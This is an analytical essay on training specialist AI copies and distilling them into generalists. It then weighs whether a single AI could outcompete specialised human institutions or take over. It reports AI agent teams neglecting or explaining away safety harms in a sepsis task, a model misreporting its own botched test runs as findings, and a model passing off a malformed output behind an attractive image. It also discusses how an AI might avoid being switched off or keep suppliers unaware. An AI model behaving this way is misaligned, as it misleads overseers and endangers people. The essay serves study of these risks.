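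DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token the student could have written at each point, which takes more memory but makes training steadier. The quantity that training minimises is

loss = Σ *wᵢ* × *D*(student ‖ expert *i*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight given to expert *i*. *D* is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(student's probability / expert's probability) over answers that the student writes. It is zero only if the student and the expert assign the same probabilities. DeepSeek used more than ten experts, and intends the student to learn each task from the relevant one. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, so some of them differed in how long they think rather than in what they know.

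### What each specialist costs

DeepSeek says that V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining, the broad first stage that produces a base model. If the figure was exactly 10% and the company divided all of it equally among the six domains, each specialist would have used 1.7% as much computing as pretraining. The average would have been lower because some of the computing went into the combined model. If post-training used 20%, the upper limit for the average specialist would be 3.3%.

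The table shows what a set of specialists would cost at these rates, with the cost of pretraining one base model as the unit.

| Number of specialists | Shared base, 1.7% per specialist | Shared base, 3.3% per specialist | A new base for every specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | about 6 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4.3 | about 102 |

So a hundred specialists that share a base would cost less than five trained separately. This assumes that new domains cost no more than the first six did, and that a narrow model needs as expensive a base as a general one. The second assumption often fails because some narrow models, such as chess networks, can be tiny. The estimate also leaves out the cost of people and data. To train V3.2 as an agent, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 task prompts.

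Cheap copying also helps organizations that don't build general models. DeepSeek publishes V4's parameters, so a hospital or a law firm can train its own specialist from them without paying for pretraining. The hospital or firm's advantage over DeepSeek would then be its data and its ability to judge the results.

### Adapters and merged weights

Full copies take up a lot of storage. V4's larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, so ten full-size experts would have 16 trillion. A low-rank adapter is much smaller because the developer leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a compact correction to some of its matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A company can keep one base model in memory and switch adapters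 between requests. But such a compact correction can't represent every change that full training could make.

Developers can also combine full specialists without further training. In task arithmetic, they subtract the base model's parameters from each specialist's to find what training changed, then add all the changes to the base. But the combined model then uses the mathematics specialist's changes on programming questions too, where they may make the answers worse.

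Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, reduce this problem by using the inputs that each layer of the network receives. For each layer, they choose the parameters that best reproduce the mathematics specialist's output on its own mathematics answers and the programming specialist's output on its own programs. The best compromise can be calculated exactly, so the method takes only a few GPU-hours per specialist. They tested it on two specialists made from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

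| Model | Average of 5 mathematics benchmarks | Average of 2 programming benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 45% |
| Mathematics specialist | 57% | 67% |
| Programming specialist | 44% | 78% |
| Merged model | 55% | 76% |

The merged model had the best average over all seven benchmarks, but compared with the specialist in the relevant field, it scored slightly lower on five, the same on one and higher on one. Training a specialist in either subject had also made it much better at the other.

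The method's results depended heavily on the choice of examples. The mathematics specialist sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. These answers were few but very long, and when the examples included them, the method did no better than task arithmetic on a hard mathematics contest.

Merging works less well when the specialists have changed more. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six extensively trained copies of a base model. The best way of merging their parameters recovered only 42% of the average improvement from specialisation.

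### Does the combined model match the specialists?

With these specialists, ordinary on-policy distillation did even worse than merging, recovering 30% of the improvement. Liang and colleagues raised this to 97% with several changes. They started the student from an average of all the models' parameters and concentrated on questions that a specialist could answer and the original model could not. They gave every specialist equal weight, however long its answers were, and used a frozen copy of the student's starting point as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. They finished with a short stage on the skills that still lagged. The specialists averaged 73.7 in their own fields and the combined model 73.6, compared with 70.1 for the original model. The combined model beat one specialist and trailed the other five by less than a point each.

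Li and colleagues show how easily the process can go wrong. They trained copies of Qwen3.5 in mathematics, programming and following instructions, at three model sizes. A student taught by all three specialists did no better on average than one taught by the best single specialist. This happened because the instruction specialist's grades varied much more than the others' and dominated the student's learning. In the 4-billion-parameter student, those grades supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start of training.

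To rebalance the feedback, the researchers multiplied each domain's grades by

(spread of all grades) / (spread of that domain's grades),

while keeping the multiplier between 0.25 and 4. Most of the benefit came from turning down the instruction specialist. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| How the model learned | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
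| Starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Grades from the best single specialist | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Grades from all three specialists | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Grades from all three, rebalanced | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Imitating answers written by the specialists | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

The rebalanced student's lead over the student of the best single specialist was small, so some of it could be chance. Imitating the specialists' written answers, much as V3.2 did, worked best at every size. But the methods used different amounts of data and computing, so the table doesn't show that imitation is better in general.

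The imitating student is good evidence that one network can hold several specialists' skills. At the largest size, it came within about 0.1 points of the mathematics and instruction specialists in their own domains and beat the programming specialist by 3 points. At the smaller sizes, it beat the mathematics and programming specialists in their domains but scored about a point below the instruction specialist in following instructions. It was the same size as each specialist, but it learned from the results of all three training runs.

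Training specialists first may produce a better generalist than training one directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use five computer programs, including an image editor and a word processor. Its success rate started at 11.3%, compared with about 75% for people. Reinforcement learning on all five programs at once raised this to 30.6%, while five separate specialists averaged 32.2%. A model trained on the specialists' successful attempts, and then by reinforcement learning on all five programs, reached 34.5%.

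Part of that gain may come from extra training, because the final model benefited from the specialists' training as well as its own. Training specialists first is also not always necessary, since the joint model in MACO-RL beat its specialists without learning from them.

Small specialists can also help train a larger generalist. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, used four specialists with 4 billion parameters each to guide a student with 8 billion. Imitating the specialists might have limited the student to their level, so the researchers instead measured how reinforcement learning had changed each specialist's preferences between tokens, and strengthened the part of the student's own updates that went in the same direction. The student reached the specialists' level with 55% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement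 learning on the mixed tasks, and eventually beat all four. That figure doesn't count the updates used to train the specialists. Still, a developer could try out many small specialists with little compute before training a large model.

### Shared blind spots and missing feedback

Copies of one base model inherit its gaps. If the base model's training data lacked the measurements that a field depends on, every copy starts without them. Copies may also make the same mistakes, which would make them poor at checking each other's work. Suppose five reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all five miss a given error once in 100,000 cases. If they all miss the same errors, 10% of errors get past all five, and the last four reviewers add nothing. Variants with different training would fall in between.

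*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* provides indirect evidence that related models can learn little from one another. It finds that distillation succeeds only if the teacher has abilities the student lacks. In one test, a student could not distinguish the output of two teachers from the same family, although one was more than four times as large. These results concern what models can learn from each other rather than which errors they share.

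Besides a copy of the base model, each specialist needs reliable feedback in its own field. When Sun and colleagues used an off-the-shelf AI model to judge attempts at using a code editor, reinforcement learning lowered the success rate from 13.0% to 11.6%. With a judge they had trained for this kind of work, the same method raised it to 34.8%.

For tasks without a simple test of correctness, DeepSeek has V4 grade its own answers against written criteria. This reduces the need for human graders, but a model that grades its own work may miss the errors it makes. A company with years of records on which treatments or investments succeeded could therefore train a better specialist from the same base model.

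### Teams of copies

Copies that divide up a job also have to coordinate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model. In the basic version, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The programmers could not message each other.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. The average cost would then be at least

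(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the test showed which goal the agents gave up.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably make safer teams, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

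Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did find a danger, they more often ignored it or explained it away. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. Statistically adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, and they explained much less of the gap on the news task.

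Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. With both in place, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team.

The agents had different roles but identical parameters, so the loss came from dividing the work rather than from specialised training. Even perfect specialists could therefore form a worse team than one generalist given the whole job.

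### Firms made of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy whose workers are software emulations of human brains, or "ems". Ems reproduce by making exact copies, usually of whole teams, and most exist only for one short task. An employer could thus put copies of the same proven team to work on many projects at once.

Hanson expects employers to copy only a few carefully chosen people. A critic at Econlib (2016) asks why they wouldn't mostly choose the most "robot-like" ones, who work constantly and never complain. The question also applies to AI, because every copy has whatever trait the employer selects. Selecting for obedience could produce agents that stick even more closely to their assigned tasks, which would make diffusion of responsibility worse.

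Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, applies the idea to the successors of today's language models in *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. In Patel's account, a firm can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, so it can afford to give each one very deep expertise. A central model sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. The copies share most factual knowledge, because facts take up few parameters, and differ mainly in their skills.

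Patel also borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves until they run every industry. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A firm made of software could copy its best division into a new market, which would make selection among firms much faster.

Lower coordination costs could make such firms very large. Patel relies on Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because arranging every piece of work through the market is costly, so they grow when internal coordination gets cheaper. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) builds a related argument on Friedrich Hayek's claim that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among many people. In the paper's model, AI weakens this obstacle by recording local knowledge and processing more of it, which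 makes central control more practical.

A common goal may not be enough to make a firm of copies work well. Patel claims that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue aims that differ from their employer's. That could remove the internal politics that economists blame for waste in conglomerates. But the agents that Srinivasan and colleagues tested had a common goal and still neglected part of it, because none of them had been given responsibility for the whole. The experiments are not a direct test, because Patel's copies would be far more capable and would exchange internal representations instead of text.

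Patel also expects the central model to keep everything its copies learn. Liang and colleagues found that ordinary distillation lost most of what six specialists had gained, but that a better method kept nearly all of it. Combining millions of copies that keep learning could be much harder.

Extra copies also use computing power. If two agents finish a job in half the time one would take, the firm saves time but no money, and the messages between them add to the cost. Copying is therefore most useful when speed matters or the work splits into parts that need little communication.

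*What fully automated firms will look like* acknowledges further limits. Following Branwen, it argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, such as profits and losses, or they may drift from what customers want. It also predicts a worse principal-agent problem at the top of the firm, because AI managers would know nearly everything about the business while shareholders would know no more than they do today.

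## A single AI against specialised human institutions

No one person can build an airliner, run a hospital or defend a country. People do these things through institutions, which divide the work among specialists and pass on what they learn. Some see this as a reason to doubt that a single AI could ever dominate the world, since it would have to beat the aircraft maker at making aircraft, the hospital at medicine and the army at war. The argument has three premises:

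1. Human power lies in specialised institutions rather than in individuals.
2. Generalists lose to specialists on the specialists' own ground.
3. A single AI would be a generalist.

It would follow that no single AI could outcompete all of these institutions.

### Who has argued this

The best-known version comes from a debate in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, who had shared a blog. They argued over whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very fast, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might soon outgrow the rest of the world, and Hanson disagreed. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued again in person in June 2011.

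Hanson restated his case in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules that each handle a narrow job, and a broadly capable system probably needs thousands of good ones. To pull far ahead, a project would have to improve most of them faster than everyone else combined, who are already working on them and selling the results. Hanson compares the idea to a medieval blacksmith forging "an industry". He still expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly every mental task, but he doubts that one small project could get there within weeks, far ahead of everyone else.

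Eric Drexler's 2019 report on comprehensive AI services describes a future in which many AI systems each provide a limited service, such as translation or engineering design, and some of them develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general AI could, so nobody would need to build a single agent with its own long-term goals, though a general agent might still work well.

In *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, the blogger titotal expects general AI to resemble a corporation, with a manager AI that contracts out work to specialists. To make a video essay, one model could write the script, another read it aloud and a third draw the pictures. That works better than training a single network on finished videos, because there is far more data for each part than for the whole. A generalist may eventually learn to imitate the specialists, but titotal thinks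 customers will prefer whatever does the job most cheaply. titotal concedes that this arrangement may not last, since skill in one field can transfer to another.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that people should want AI systems to be specialised. Engineers can test a narrow system more thoroughly and give it access only to what its job requires. The paper criticises the European Union's AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones, and compares this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes.

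None of these writers claims that a generalist must lose to every specialist. That premise comes from LeCun and from Goldfeder and colleagues. Much of Hanson's argument would therefore still hold if the premise were disproved, as would the safety argument for specialised AI.

### How specialised are human institutions?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks. By that definition an airline is specialised, because it sells little besides flights. But it employs pilots, mechanics, lawyers and accountants, and someone has to coordinate them.

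A company that runs many trained copies of one base model would have a similar structure. One copy could handle contracts, another could handle maintenance schedules, and a third could manage the other two. People may disagree about whether this is a single AI, but if one developer controls all the copies, the distinction matters little to the institutions competing with the system. The premise that a single AI would be a generalist holds here for the system as a whole but not for the individual copies.

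Some of the most powerful human institutions are also broad. A national government runs courts, schools and an army, and a conglomerate operates in several industries. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the company towns of the 19th and 20th centuries, where one employer also provided the housing, shops and schools, as a warning about breadth. They argue that no organisation could efficiently be employer, priest, carer and police officer at once. But a landlord who can also dismiss his tenants from their jobs has a conflict of interest, which might have made the towns fail even if every service had been excellent.

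### The standard that a general AI has to meet

The AI cases give limited support to the premise that generalists lose. General models overtook specialised ones in finance, programming and mathematics, usually with more computing power, while specialised systems still lead in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and chess. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves cite Stein's paradox, a statistical result that favours generality. Suppose someone has to estimate three or more unrelated quantities from noisy measurements, such as a town's rainfall, a baseball player's batting average and the price of tea. Moving all the estimates slightly towards a common point gives a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity separately, whatever the true values are.

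However, the paradox concerns the total error across the three estimates, so one estimate can get worse while the others improve by more. The paradox therefore shows that breadth can help average performance, but it doesn't settle how breadth affects peak performance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that pooling data takes more computation and gives malicious users more ways to corrupt the result.

A general AI may outperform a specialised human institution even if the best specialised AI always beats the best general one. Suppose a law firm scores 60 on some measure of legal work, a general AI scores 80 and an AI built only for law scores 95. Specialisation has made the firm better than an untrained person, but human memory, attention and working speed limit how much it can improve the firm's work.

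If specialists always win, then the specialised AI wins in the law example. The premise would therefore protect specialised human institutions from a general AI, but not from a specialised one.

The law firm can respond by using the specialised AI or the general one. Its lawyers would then have an AI that scores 80 or 95, plus whatever they can add. titotal expects such arrangements to be common, because leasing another company's trained model is usually easier than building one. Organisations that use AI in different ways would then compete with each other, and a lone AI would have an advantage only if people slowed the work down or if its developer kept the best model for itself.

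### How large would the AI's budget be?

LeCun's claim that specialised machines win assumed that general ones had similar computing resources. A general AI might have far more than any single rival. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of memory for AI chips from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how much work the chips could do. If they ran today's most capable models day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, the agents would match the hours of about 8 billion employees.

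These totals cover the whole world's supply. If one company used a tenth of that supply to run top models, it would have as many working hours as 14 million to 70 million employees. That is 140 to 700 hours for every hour worked by a specialised firm with 100,000 staff, but only 0.14 to 0.7 hours for every hour worked by all US knowledge workers combined. The budget reply is therefore strong if the AI competes with institutions one at a time, but weak if it has to beat them all at once.

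Hours are also a poor measure of the value of the work. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality varies, and much of the hardware will be used for other things, such as training new models.

Hanson's argument can be put in similar terms. Suppose a project has a fraction *f* of the world's resources for innovation and uses them *m* times as productively as everyone else. It innovates faster than the rest of the world combined only if

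*m* > (1 − *f*) / *f*.

The project would have to be 999 times as productive if it had a thousandth of the resources, but only 9 times as productive if it had a tenth. Hanson had in mind small projects with a tiny share of world resources, and leading AI companies are no longer that small. Five cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, with an average share of about 14% each, for which the formula gives 6. That figure understates how productive they would need to be, because they rent out much of their computing power and innovation also needs people, laboratories and factories.

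Hanson's picture of separate modules also fits recent AI poorly. Developers have improved performance in medicine, programming and mathematics together by training one larger model, instead of improving a separate module for each. His point about rivals has more support. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP almost simultaneously, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field. If several developers have similar models, an institution threatened by one developer's AI can buy from a competitor.

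In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson argues that a runaway AI would require three rare things at once: a very sudden advance, one that improves abilities broadly, and one that a single project keeps secret for a long time. If, for illustration, each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two are correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would probably advance suddenly. If the first always came with the second, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

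### What institutions have besides skill

Much of an institution's power comes from legal authority, property, records and trust rather than skill at a task, so it doesn't depend on whether generalists beat specialists. A judge's ruling binds people because the law gives it force, and an AI that reasons better about the same case can't issue one. A mining company owns its mine, and a hospital has its patients' records, a licence to treat them and, ideally, their trust.

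Institutions can lose these advantages more easily than it seems. An AI company can buy a mine or pay for access to records, and a legislature can let software make decisions that the law used to reserve for people. Legal authority also protects institutions less against a hostile AI than against an ordinary competitor, because an AI that ignores the law would not need a licence, though it would need some way to avoid being caught and switched off.

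An institution could keep some work even after an AI surpasses it at every task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which trade can benefit both sides even if one is more productive at everything. Suppose that in a day an AI can produce either 100 market analyses or 100 engineering designs, while a firm can produce either 10 analyses or 2 designs. To produce one analysis, the AI gives up one design, while the firm gives up only a fifth of a design. Both gain if the AI concentrates on designs and trades the firm, say, half a design for each analysis.

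But even if the theory holds, the firm may not earn enough to survive. The AI could produce the firm's ten analyses in a tenth of a day, so nobody would pay the firm more for them than the price of a tenth of a day of the AI's time. If computing becomes cheap enough, that amount won't cover the wages of the firm's staff.

Institutions may also benefit from having different kinds of people. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that major discoveries usually come from groups whose members think differently. It relies partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about problems too hard for any one solver to master. Suppose an engineer has improved a design as far as she can. A colleague with the same training would get stuck at the same point, but someone with other methods might find a change that she can build on. Under the theorem's assumptions,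 a diverse group can be expected to beat a group of the best individuals.

Diversity can also keep an unpopular idea alive. For decades most researchers thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, partly because an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right. A million copies of one model might all have dropped the idea at the same time.

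Singer and Garzino Demo, however, offer this as a case for building diverse teams of AI agents, not as a defence of human institutions. They expect working in groups to cause fewer problems for such agents than for people. The sepsis experiment described earlier, in which teams of agents neglected safety more than single agents did, suggests that those problems can still be substantial. A developer could vary the training of its copies, but we don't know whether they would then differ as usefully as rival laboratories do.

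### The pace of organisational change

If institutions survive by adopting AI, the speed of adoption matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

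Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They would next ask whether drug testing itself could become faster without becoming less safe. They announce a new research organisation in the article and offer little data on how fast companies or governments are changing.

Slow change could help or hurt human institutions. A hospital regulator that takes years to approve a treatment slows every developer, including one with a far better general AI. But where newcomers are free to enter a market, slow change by existing firms helps the newcomers. An old insurance company that takes ten years to reorganise its offices around AI, for example, may lose to a new one that never had those offices.

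Government offices are harder to compete with from outside. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that general AI offers the prospect of a bureaucracy without people.

### Would an AI have to win everywhere?

The original argument concludes that no single AI could outcompete *all* specialised institutions. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI may need to win in only a few decisive fields. Conquering armies did not have to farm better than the people they conquered. Similarly, an AI that could break into any computer, or that controlled a country's weapons, might gain power over bakeries and universities without being able to bake or teach well.

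This reply is weaker the more the decisive fields rely on the others. An AI runs in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts supplied by people in thousands of firms. Hanson's remark that industry "sits in thousands of places" applies to this supply chain too. If an AI won only at hacking, some of those people could still cut off its power. It could avoid this by keeping its suppliers willing or unaware, or by waiting until machines do their work. It will therefore probably need to win in fewer fields as more of the economy is automated.

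### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models have to find the background information themselves. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

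All of these outputs would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing the staff, since the models may have satisfied the easier requirements. However, they had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

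The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

Results on freelance work are similar but have changed faster. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients commissioned in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and less than a year later Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. Developers have released stronger models since.

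Some failures were hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's results as human judges did. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the AI, so the length of an institution's projects may be less of an obstacle than expected.

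Both tests compare AI with individuals. A few results from earlier sections compare it with groups, but only on one narrow output that a computer can score or check.

| Test | Human side | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, October 2026 | The standard for one organisation's employees | Best models met 65% of the requirements |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | A paid professional on each project | At least as good on 15.8% of projects |
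| Forecasts of US COVID-19 admissions, 2024–25 | Combined forecast of dozens of expert teams | Average error of 26, compared with 29 |
| Navier–Stokes problem, 2026 | Generations of mathematicians | Solved |

The contrast between the first two rows and the last two fits what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

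None of this tests an AI against a whole institution. Besides forecasting admissions, a public health agency has to persuade hospitals to share data, decide what to tell the public and answer to a government when it is wrong. A proper test might give an AI the same capital and legal rights as an established firm and compare the two over several years. An AI might pass tests of every separate task and still fail to run the organisation. It might also fail many of those tests and still replace the organisation by providing the same service in another way, as online shops did with department stores.

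### If generalists overtake specialists

If general AI systems become the best at every important task, nobody can rely on specialisation to limit the power of a single system. But one AI wouldn't necessarily dominate, because several developers may have equally good generalists, and each system would still need chips, electricity and people willing to cooperate with it. The outcome would depend on how long one developer could stay ahead, on who controlled the physical assets and on whether governments kept the power to intervene.

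El-Mhamdi and colleagues would worry about depending on one system even without a bid for power. They argue that models with more parameters are harder to protect against corrupted training data and leaks of private information, and that a broad web-based training set makes malicious material harder to find. They point to the 2023 breach of Microsoft's online email service, which compromised US institutions and, in their view, may have endangered all of the company's customers. A flaw in a general AI that ran hospitals, banks and power stations could affect all of them at once.

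### If specialists keep their lead

If specialised systems remain better, no single network can be the best at everything, and a general AI would have to use specialised tools or train specialised copies of itself. Human institutions would be safer only if they controlled those specialised systems. One company could own the best system in every field and gain much the same power as the owner of a single superior generalist. An institution without good AI would still lose, but to a specialised rival rather than a general one.

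The people who expect or prefer this world disagree about its dangers. titotal thinks it would be hard for narrow modules to go rogue, because a malevolent chess engine can only output chess moves. titotal worries mainly about a manager AI that is reckless with excellent tools but lacks the general skill to defeat humanity's countermeasures, and about one that learns to build new AIs and so begins to improve itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think a narrow system can do great harm while doing exactly its job. They believe a recommendation algorithm, which only suggests what to watch or read, can threaten a democracy if it amplifies hatred and people act on it.

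People could misuse Drexler's services, since one that designs medicines for one customer could design poisons for another. Hanson is troubled less by specialised AI than by the assumption of a sudden takeover, and expects smarter machines to speed up growth across the economy, perhaps unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whether general or specialised AI wins, so they put more weight on making society resilient to attacks and accidents than on the design of any one model.
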